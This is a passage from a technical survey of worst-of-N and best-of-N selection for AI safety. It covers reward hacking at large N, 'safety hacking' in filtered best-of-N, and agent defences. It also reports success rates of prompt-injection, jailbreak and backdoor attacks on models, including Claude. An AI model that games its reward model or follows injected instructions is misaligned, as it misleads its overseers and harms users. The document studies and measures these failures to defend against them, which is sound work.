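Xiao and colleagues advise against using the lowest-scoring response as the negative example, but none of their benchmarks measures harmful replies. AlpacaEval 2, for example, measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions. Their advice could be wrong for safety, where the lowest-scoring response may be the one that matters.

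Suppose one of 200 replies gives usable instructions for a weapon and scores −8, while the other 199 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two standard deviations below the mean of all 200 scores is about −2.3. A developer who uses the reply nearest that point as the negative example trains against an ordinary poor answer, not directly against the weapon instructions. Taking the lowest-scoring of five random replies would select the instructions only 2.5% of the time, while taking the lowest of all 200 would always select them.

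*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest safety experiment. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt and used the one a cost model rated most harmful as the rejected response. The chosen response had to be safe, and they favoured helpful answers over terse refusals. The baseline was DPO on the ready-made pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the share of harmful replies to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, after safety training and again after further training on ordinary instructions.

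| Model | Ready-made pairs | Pairs from 50 samples | Ready-made pairs, after further training | Pairs from 50 samples, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |

The new pairs helped Alpaca and Vicuna but made no real difference to Mistral until the further training. So the most harmful of 50 responses can work as the rejected response in safety training. The experiment can't show that it works better than a milder one, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a milder one and also changed the chosen responses. The harmful rate also describes ordinary replies, so it doesn't show how the models would perform if an attacker sampled repeatedly.

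The method also depends on finding a harmful reply among the 50 sampled replies. When there is none, the negative example is an unhelpful reply or the one with the worst balance of safety and helpfulness. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 samples, about 95% of prompts would produce no harmful example. Catching rarer failures requires a larger N, but increasing N hurt general quality in the DPO experiments.

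Pukdee and colleagues tested reward models on safety, using four candidate responses per prompt and drawing the rejected response at random from those that were not the best. Adding more low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This suggests that poor responses help reward models learn the boundary between safe and harmful responses, but the experiment didn't test always using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

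The lowest-scoring reply may be malformed text or a rare dangerous answer. To discard the first and keep the second, a developer could use the lowest-scoring reply as the rejected response only when a second judge confirms that it is harmful, and use a less extreme reply otherwise. A limited literature search found no test of this rule. It also found no study that trains models on safety pairs with either extreme or milder rejected responses and then compares the worst of many replies from each model.

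## What a deployer should do with N candidate responses

A deployer who draws N candidates has to choose one to return to the user. Taken literally, worst-of-N sampling would return the one with the lowest reward. A simple statistical model shows how much this would lower the reward and when it could help.

### The cost of returning the lowest score

Suppose that a response's score and its true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with score $s$ then has an average quality of $\rho s$. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal numbers. By symmetry the expected minimum is $-m_N$, so

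$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality of the lowest-scoring response}] = -\rho\, m_N.$$

The value of $m_N$ is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. With $\rho = 0.5$ and N = 16, a deployer who returns the lowest-scoring response gets one that is on average about 0.9 standard deviations worse than a single random draw, despite paying for 16 responses. Returning the highest-scoring response gives an average improvement of the same size over a random draw.

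The rule also makes very bad answers more common. In the same example, the lowest-scoring response is among the worst 1% in quality about 5.6% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for the highest-scoring response.

A less accurate scorer reduces the loss but doesn't produce a gain. With $\rho = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.18 standard deviations, and with $\rho = 0$ the rule is equivalent to generating 16 responses and picking one at random. Taking the minimum helps only if $\rho$ is negative. In that case the deployer can reverse the sign of the score and take the maximum, which selects the same response and means that higher scores tend to indicate better responses.

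A deployer may not know the sign of $\rho$. The expected gain from taking the maximum is $m_N$ times the average of $\rho$ over the deployer's uncertainty, so taking the minimum is better in expectation only if that average is negative. The deployer can also check the sign easily. With 100 responses that have reliable quality labels, they can estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.15 at 95% confidence. If the estimate is near zero, the deployer needs a different score.

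### A score that prefers compliance to refusal

Choosing the lowest-scoring response looks most attractive when responses to a harmful request are scored for helpfulness. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, a refusal may score poorly because it is unhelpful, while full instructions score well. Best-of-N would then favour the instructions, and the lowest-scoring response would often be a refusal. Someone who tested only prompts like this might conclude that the lowest-scoring response is the safe choice.

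On ordinary requests, the same rule picks the vaguest or most mistaken answer. Suppose that $\rho$ is −0.5 for the 1% of requests that are harmful and 0.5 for the rest. Returning the lowest-scoring of 16 candidates still loses about 0.87 standard deviations on average. The deployer could apply the rule only to harmful requests, but would need a classifier to recognise them. With such a classifier, the system could instead refuse those requests or score the candidates for safety.

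Even on harmful requests, choosing the least helpful candidate isn't reliable. That candidate might be a garbled set of instructions that is still dangerous, because a helpfulness score may rank it below a polite refusal.

### Overrated responses at the top

Choosing a low-scoring response is a bad way to avoid reward hacking. Some of the highest-scoring responses may exploit the reward model's mistakes, but a low score usually means that the response is poor, and only sometimes that the reward model has underrated it.

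Suppose 1% of responses exploit a flaw in the reward model. They score 5 but have a quality of −2. The other 99% follow the normal model with $\rho = 0.5$. The table shows the average quality of the selected response.

| N | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.77 |
| 100 | −0.81 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | −2.00 | −1.62 |

At N = 1,000, the highest-scoring response is almost always an exploit and is even worse than the lowest-scoring one. A single random draw is better than both, with an average quality of −0.02. The correlation between score and quality over all responses is still about 0.35, so checking it would not reveal the problem. A deployer who has overdone best-of-N should select less aggressively or improve the score, and most of the cautious rules that researchers have proposed do one of these.

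### Selecting less aggressively

Inference-time pessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, favours high scores without always taking the highest. It aims to multiply each response's probability under the base policy by

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Responses that score below $\lambda$ are never selected, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. A larger $\beta$ keeps the selection closer to the base policy. The algorithm has three steps:

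1. Draw N responses and find the $\lambda$ for which their weights average 1.
2. Draw a fresh set of N responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one further random draw if the algorithm accepts none.

In the example with exploits, setting $\beta$ to about 0.45 gives $\lambda = 0$. Exploits then make up about 11% of the output, and the average quality is 0.33. These figures no longer depend on N once N is large enough for the algorithm to work well.

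The straight line comes from a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when selection concentrates on responses that are rare under the base policy. Those are also the responses on which the reward model is most likely to be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary base responses. Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good target policy, up to a constant factor, by

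$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $C$ measures how rare the target policy's responses are under the base policy. If the target draws evenly from the best 1% of the base policy's output, $C$ is 100. Raising N makes a good candidate more likely to appear, which shrinks the first term, but it also gives the reward model's mistakes more chances to win, which increases the second.

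The guaranteed shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for best-of-N with the best $N$, and to $\varepsilon$ for pessimism with the best $\beta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring the other factors. But the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and a deployer usually knows neither.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As N increased, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of pessimism didn't fall. This makes pessimism useful to a deployer who can't tell at what N the accuracy of best-of-N will start to fall.

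### The case for ordinary best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is a poor use of computation. They point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than pessimism, either in accuracy or the number of samples needed. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to the choice of objective, since average reward depends on the size of the scores, whereas win rate depends only on their order.

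They therefore measure the reward model by how often it ranks two ordinary responses wrongly, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The shortfall in win rate for best-of-N is then at most about

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}),$$

plus a term for the part of the target policy that N draws are too few to reproduce. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower limit that applies to every selection rule, and well-tuned best-of-N matches it up to a logarithmic factor. They show too that pessimism can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than a simpler rule of their own.

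Too large an N still causes reward hacking, but a simpler rule prevents it. The system draws N responses, keeps the top $1/M$ by score, and returns one of those at random. However large N is, no response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base policy. In the example with exploits and M = 10, exploits make up 10% of the output and the average quality is 0.61, compared with −2.00 for best-of-1,000. The deployer still has to tune M, but drawing more samples no longer does damage.

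This is a good argument for best-of-N when the aim is answers that people prefer, but a weaker one when the aim is safety. A policy that gives a catastrophic reply 1% of the time loses at most one percentage point of win rate from those replies, and it could lose just as much if they were only clumsy. A policy can therefore have a near-optimal win rate and still give catastrophic replies unacceptably often.

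### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimism in Huang and colleagues' version restrains the whole distribution, so it holds back good unusual responses along with bad ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The predictor should do this well for responses like those it trained on and badly for strange ones. Its squared error, $\alpha(x,y)$, becomes a penalty:

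$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

The system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. This $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength and is unrelated to the cutoff in pessimism.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. They also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell of the table shows the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

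| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N. On the other two tests, picking the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. This result favors the penalty, but it also means the reward model was a poor basis for choosing answers on those tests, and combining the two scores only partly corrected for this.

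Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a wordy, wrong solution from first of 1,000 candidates to 996th, but that solution also ignored the required answer format, which would have made it unfamiliar regardless of its reasoning. The predictor's design also matters. Larger predictors that reproduced the representations more accurately gave lower final accuracy, probably because they also learned to reproduce unfamiliar responses.

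Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. It should help against harmful replies that are rare and strange. But if the model usually complies with a certain kind of harmful request, compliance is the familiar response and the penalty won't catch it.

### The lowest score across several judges

Another cautious rule scores every candidate with several reward models, gives each candidate its lowest score, and returns the candidate for which that score is highest:

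$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i}\ \min_{j}\ r_j(x,y_i).$$

The formula takes the minimum over judges, not over responses as worst-of-N does. An example with three invented replies and three judges shows the difference.

| Reply | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

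Reply A has the best average, but one judge has serious doubts about it. The cautious rule returns B, which all three judges find acceptable. Returning the lowest-scoring response would give the user C, which every judge ranks last.

The rule works well when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges overrates 10% of bad replies. If their errors are independent, all three overrate the same bad reply only 0.1% of the time. If half of each judge's errors come from a flaw all three share, the figure is at least 5%. Reward models trained on the same preference data may well share flaws. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states in its subtitle that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

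The judges' scores also need a common scale. If one judge gives lower scores than the others, its score will nearly always be the minimum and the rest will have little influence. Converting each judge's scores to ranks within the base policy's output would fix this when all the judges assess the same quality. It would be a mistake for a judge of serious harm, because a reply's rank doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

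### Safety hacking

Many deployers use a safety filter together with a reward model. The system returns the highest-reward candidate that passes the filter and abstains if none does. If it couldn't abstain, it would have to return a response even when every candidate was dangerous.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* shows how this arrangement can fail as N grows. The filter mistakenly passes a few unsafe replies, and the reward model, which chooses among everything that passed, may rate them highly. Safety hacking means selecting one of these unsafe replies. The paper calls the filter's mistakes "contamination" and the extra harm from ranking "amplification".

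If 1% of the base policy's replies are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe reply, the system selects one of them whenever it draws one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$, or 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. Even if some safe replies score higher, the probability of selecting an unsafe reply still approaches 1 as N grows if, at sufficiently high scores, the unsafe replies that pass greatly outnumber the safe ones. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors, because the average gives rare replies almost no weight.

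A simulation shows the effect of unequal errors in the reward. Of the simulated candidates, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The reward errors are five times as spread out for unsafe replies as for safe ones. As N increases from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rises from 2.3% to 99.96%. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass keeps the rate near 2.3%.

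The experiment with real models used 714 harmful prompts, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked them. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, was used to label which responses were unsafe. When the system gave an answer, safety hacking occurred 9.1% of the time at N = 1 and 13.4% at N = 256. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reduced the rate at N = 256 to 6.8%, with the same candidates and filter.

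The increase with Beaver came from ranking. At N = 256, only 1.6% of answers were unsafe because no safe candidate had passed. Another 11.7% were unsafe because an unsafe candidate outscored all the safe ones, and using Skywork instead cut this to 5.3%. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a training method that learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Its reward covers only helpfulness, which may explain why it favoured unsafe replies. Beaver is a real example of the helpfulness score that prefers compliance.

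The size of these effects depends on the HarmBench classifier's accuracy, since nobody knows the true safety of all 228,608 candidate replies across the test and validation prompts. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than the absolute rates because both used the same labels.

The paper also applies Huang and colleagues' pessimism to the replies that pass the filter. It proves that the rate of safety hacking, $p$, satisfies

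$$|p-\kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the unsafe share of the replies that pass. Here $C$ measures how strongly the selection rule concentrates on particular replies, with $C = 1$ for a random choice. The bound doesn't depend on N, but it can be loose. With $\kappa$ at 1% and $C$ at only 2, it allows a rate of up to about 11%. Pessimism kept the rate closer to that of random choice when Beaver did the ranking. With Skywork it did worse than best-of-N, at 8.7% against 6.8%, because it made less use of a reward model that was steering towards safe replies.

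### Putting a price on harm

A deployer can also trade helpfulness against harm instead of imposing a threshold. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, select with the score

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y),$$

where $c$ is a harm cost and $\lambda$ is its price. They choose $\lambda$ from a small set of calibration prompts, with several base responses to each. Raising the price never increases the average cost of the ideal reweighted policy, so a simple binary search finds the price at which that cost meets the deployer's budget. This replaces a hand-picked penalty with one tied to a stated target. Chittepu and colleagues report that best-of-N with this score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harm among the inference-time methods they tested, and came close to methods that retrain the model.

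The budget limits average harm, so it protects only weakly against rare disasters. If one reply in 1,000 has a harm of 50 and the rest have none, the average harm is only 0.05. A high enough reward can also outweigh any particular harm. If the score is the reward minus twice the harm, a reply with reward 9 and harm 3 scores 3 and beats a harmless reply with reward 2. A deployer who wants to rule out a particular kind of answer still needs a veto.

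The calculation that sets the penalty weight on cost also assumes a smoothly reweighted base policy. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses gives a somewhat different distribution, so a deployer should measure the average cost again at the N in use. The deployer should also remeasure it when the prompts change, since a weight calibrated on everyday questions may be far too low for users who are trying to cause harm.

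### Trying again until the checkers approve

Safety hacking gets worse with N because the system ranks every reply that passes. A system can avoid this by drawing replies one at a time and returning the first one that enough checkers approve. That reply is a random draw from the approved ones, so allowing more attempts doesn't increase the share of returned replies that are unsafe.

Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, and each of three independent checkers approves 95% of safe replies and 10% of unsafe ones. If all three must approve, about one in 85,000 returned replies is unsafe, and the system needs 1.2 attempts on average. If two approvals are enough, about one in 3,500 is unsafe. Requiring unanimity means the lowest of the three scores must clear a threshold, so this is another minimum over judges, and shared errors weaken it in the same way. If all three checkers miss the same 5% of unsafe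 replies, about one in 1,700 returned replies is unsafe even when approval must be unanimous.

The rule needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker has found a prompt to which 99.9% of replies are unsafe. With three independent checkers and unlimited attempts, the system will eventually return a reply, which will be unsafe 54% of the time. If it instead abstains after five failed attempts, it returns an unsafe reply about 0.5% of the time and abstains more than 99% of the time. A deployer can also treat many rejections in a row as a sign that the request is dangerous. An attacker who resubmits the prompt gets a new set of attempts each time, so the deployer also has to count attempts across requests.

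### Sampling the worst outcomes before an agent acts

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, often by calling tools such as email or a payment system. A bad step can do damage immediately, so it is useful to estimate beforehand how badly an action might turn out. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this by sampling many possible outputs for an action and looking at the worst of them. The sampling happens while the agent is running, and the samples are used only to decide whether it may go ahead.

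At each step, the agent proposes an action and the system samples 200 candidate outputs for it. Fixed rules and a language model give each output a risk score, which is higher for things like sending data to an outside address or making an irreversible change. The system takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of scores, much like CVaR. The whole task has a risk budget of 20. If the average is below the remaining budget, the system subtracts the step's risk from the budget and the agent continues. If the average is above it, the system cancels the action, returns to the previous state and has the agent try something else. After several failed attempts, three in the paper's example, the system gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

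Because the steps share a budget, a risky early step can make the system stricter later. A check that treated each step separately would allow a long series of moderately risky actions.

Pan and colleagues tested the method with four large language models on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents. Direct prompt injection puts malicious instructions into the user's prompt, and indirect injection puts them into material the agent reads. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes the agent's behaviour. The table shows the average attack success rate across the four models.

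| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | Tail-risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

Performance on tasks without an attack stayed about the same, at 63.6% compared with 61.8% for no defence. The improvements against attacks are large, but an agent that still follows nearly half of direct attacks is not safe to use unsupervised with a payment system.

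The evidence that the tail matters comes from testing versions of the system with one part removed. With GPT-5.2 under direct attack, the full method let 48.4% of attacks succeed. Using the average cost instead of the tail raised this to 77.8%, and using a single sample instead of 200 raised it to 72.4%. Both figures are higher than the 69.8% with no defence, although a weak check shouldn't make an agent easier to attack. The comparison supports looking at the tail, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

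The method gives more weight to higher-cost outputs within the tail, and removing this weighting made results clearly worse. This is hard to explain, because in the reported settings the highest-cost of the 200 outputs gets only about 5% more weight than the lowest-cost one in the tail, so the weighted average is nearly the same as an unweighted one.

Because the tail is averaged, a single terrible outcome may also not be enough to stop an action. The tail contains 11 of the 200 samples. If one has a cost of 100 and the other ten each have a cost of 1, the average is 10, and an agent with its full budget of 20 would go ahead. Using the maximum instead would stop the action, but it would also let one mistaken cost estimate block a harmless action. Both versions would usually miss an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 samples, since it has only about a 2% chance of appearing among the 200.

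The method takes 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defence, mostly because of the sampling. Its effect on ordinary work is harder to judge. The 36.7% rate of wrongly flagged harmless cases that Pan and colleagues report for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, mixes wrongful blocking with ordinary failure. It is exactly the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, and the same measure gives 43.3% for the agent with no defence. It is more informative to compare results with and without the defence, which raised the share of tasks completed from 56.7% to 63.3% and cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 3.9%.

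## Evaluations that report the worst of several responses

A benchmark that samples one answer per question measures the average quality of a model's answers. Some evaluations instead sample several answers to each question and report the lowest score, or the chance that every attempt succeeds. The result depends on how much the answers vary and how reliably the judge scores them.

### Worst-at-k in medicine

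Suppose a benchmark has M cases and $s_{j1}, \dots, s_{jk}$ are the scores of k answers to case j. Worst-at-k is the expected lowest score, averaged over the cases:

$$\text{Worst@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\big[\min(s_{j1},\dots,s_{jk})\big].$$

When k = 1, the expected minimum is the ordinary average. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies the formula to 74 dental cases. The model answers each case ten times, and the evaluators estimate the expected minimum from random subsets of the ten scores.

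The best-known use of worst-of-N reporting is in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 5,000 conversations come with 48,562 criteria written by doctors, according to TechRound, about ten per conversation. Each criterion can add up to ten points, or subtract points if the answer misleads the user. A grader based on GPT-4.1 checks the answer against the criteria and scores it between 0 and 1.

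The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on HealthBench and its older GPT-4o averaged 0.32. According to the article, HealthBench also tests worst-case performance, because one wrong answer about health can matter more than many correct ones.

Average scores have risen a little since then. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports 65.1 out of 100 for the model it introduces and 63.3 for GPT-5.2-High. A limited literature search found no worst-at-k scores on HealthBench for these newer models, so it is unclear whether the worst answers have also improved.

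*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* has more detailed results for six models from mid-2025. Its repeated test used 60 clinical cases, with ten answers to each and DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. DeepSeek-R1's own score was between about 0.6 and 0.8 for k up to three, and fell to about 0.4 at k = 10. OpenAI's o3 levelled off at about 0.4 from k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by k = 10. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored highest at every k but lost about a third of its score.

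Several of the benchmark's authors work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, so MedGPT's lead needs independent confirmation. DeepSeek-R1 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and it may have favoured answers that resemble its own. The size of the declines is more credible than the ranking, since every model's performance declined substantially.

A worst-at-k score has to be read together with the average, because a low score can mean that a model's answers are usually poor rather than erratic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 at k = 10, but it had also scored below 0.4 on all 30 of the benchmark's criteria in the main test. Most of its answers were poor by this benchmark's standard, so the worst of ten could not score much lower.

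The worst-of-N score also depends on whether scoring is all-or-nothing or graded. At least eight of the 30 criteria are all-or-nothing, such as whether the model avoids a drug that is forbidden for the patient. If a model gets such a case right 90% of the time, its average score is 0.90 but its expected worst score in ten responses is 0.35. On a graded case, a slightly worse answer loses only a few points.

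### The chance that every attempt succeeds

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the lowest of k scores is 1 only when every attempt passes. The expected lowest score is therefore the probability that all k attempts pass. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this metric as pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", for AI agents that handle customer service.

It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) defines both from the same results. If $y_{ir}$ is 1 when attempt r at task i succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for N tasks and R attempts at each,

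$$\text{pass@}R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_r y_{ir}, \qquad \text{pass}^R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_r y_{ir}.$$

Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on several candidate programs and keep one that works. A customer who wants a refund can't choose among several attempts, and an airline handling thousands of similar requests needs its agent to get all of them right.

The original test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4 played the customer, following hidden instructions, while the agent looked up records and changed orders or bookings. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database was correct. A program, rather than a language model, graded the result by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent had given the customer the required information.

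GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks and about 35% at the airline tasks. It had about a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a retail task.

If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each retail task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was much higher, so the tasks must have differed in difficulty. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks, and solved each of the others 48% of the time, would match the reported results almost exactly. An agent with the same success rate on every task would need a rate well above 61% to reach the same pass^8.

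*IDA-Bench* (2025), which tests interactive data analysis, found a steeper fall. DeepSeek-V3 met the required standard on 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but on only 5% in all three attempts. The paper suggests that some of the single-attempt successes were partly guesswork.

Evaluators in 2026 still use the metric, sometimes with far more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The agent passes only if it makes the required changes to the database and no others. This test is stricter and more useful than checking only whether the task got done, because an agent that issues the right refund but also cancels an unrelated order has caused harm.

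*SEATauBench* (2026), which translates this kind of test into Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent always repeats its successes. It can mislead when reported alone, because an agent that solves the same tenth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest gets a ratio of 1.

### Averaging the worst tenth

OpenAI used a different measure to study whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) combined each of 60 requests that violate OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks. The grader from StrongREJECT, an existing benchmark of harmful requests, then scored every response for "goodness", where higher is safer.

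Their metric, goodness@0.1, averages the worst 10% of responses to each request and then averages over the requests. If $g_{(1)}(x) \le g_{(2)}(x) \le \dots$ are the sorted scores for request x, then

$$\text{goodness@}0.1 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{(i)}(x),$$

where M is the number of requests and m is a tenth of the number of responses to each. With 35 responses, that is three or four. This is conditional value at risk at 10%, computed across different attacks instead of repeated samples from one prompt. Zaremba and colleagues compare it to an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best on each request and picks one of them at random.

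Averaging the worst several responses makes the score less sensitive to a single grading mistake, but also to a single real failure. If 34 responses are perfectly safe and one gives full instructions, the minimum is 0, but the average of the worst four is 0.75. This average is better for comparing models than for deciding whether any dangerous response is possible.

Goodness@0.1 rose almost steadily as o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models, used more computation to reason before answering. This is good evidence that longer reasoning helped against a fixed list of jailbreaks, but not that it would help against attackers who adapt.

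The same study also measured how many attempts human attackers needed. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview violate a policy, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8 and showed no trend, and each average is based on just 20 successful prompts. Counting attempts measures the attacker's effort directly and doesn't require choosing N in advance.

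### Attack success after many attempts

Some developers publish similar figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The usual measure is the share of cases in which at least one of k attacks succeeds. If resisting an attack counts as a pass, this share equals one minus pass^k. The figures below are all for prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude models.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
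|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the Opus 4.5 results, and VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results. Gray Swan is an outside security firm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 dates from July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the passage containing the figures in the last two rows.

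The increase for Opus 4.5 is large, but smaller than independent attempts would produce. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some cases and almost never in others. Multiplying the single-attempt rate by the number of attempts would therefore exaggerate the risk here.

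Results for one model also vary widely between tests. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases after 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that figure to 57.1%. In another VentureBeat report, a stronger attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, about 14 times the rate in the table. An evaluator should compare two models only on the same test, with the same number of attempts.

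Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 meet that condition. With one attempt, an attacker succeeds 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5, so the models look almost equally safe. After 15 attempts, the rates are 5.5% and 2.0%, and the gap has grown from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The ratio between the rates has hardly changed, so the extra attempts made an existing difference easier to measure.

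Repeated attempts can also distinguish models whose true single-attempt success rates are equal. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt in every case against one model, while against another it always succeeds in 5% of cases and never in the rest. Both models have a single-attempt rate of 5%, but after 15 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 54% of cases against the first and still only 5% against the second. The second model's developer can look for the few vulnerable cases and fix them, whereas the first model is vulnerable in every case.

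The same card reports 15-attempt rates for other companies' models on this benchmark, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison and its own model came first, so an independent replication would be useful.

A rate of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the true rate may be higher. Opus 5's browser agent resisted the attacks in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios, at 95% confidence.

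### When the metric measures the judge

The main objection to all these measures is that taking the worst of many scores also selects the judge's worst mistakes. Suppose all of a model's responses are safe, but the judge flags 1% of them as harmful. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 responses about 63% of the time. An evaluator who trusts the judge would wrongly conclude that an attacker who samples 100 responses will usually get a harmful one.

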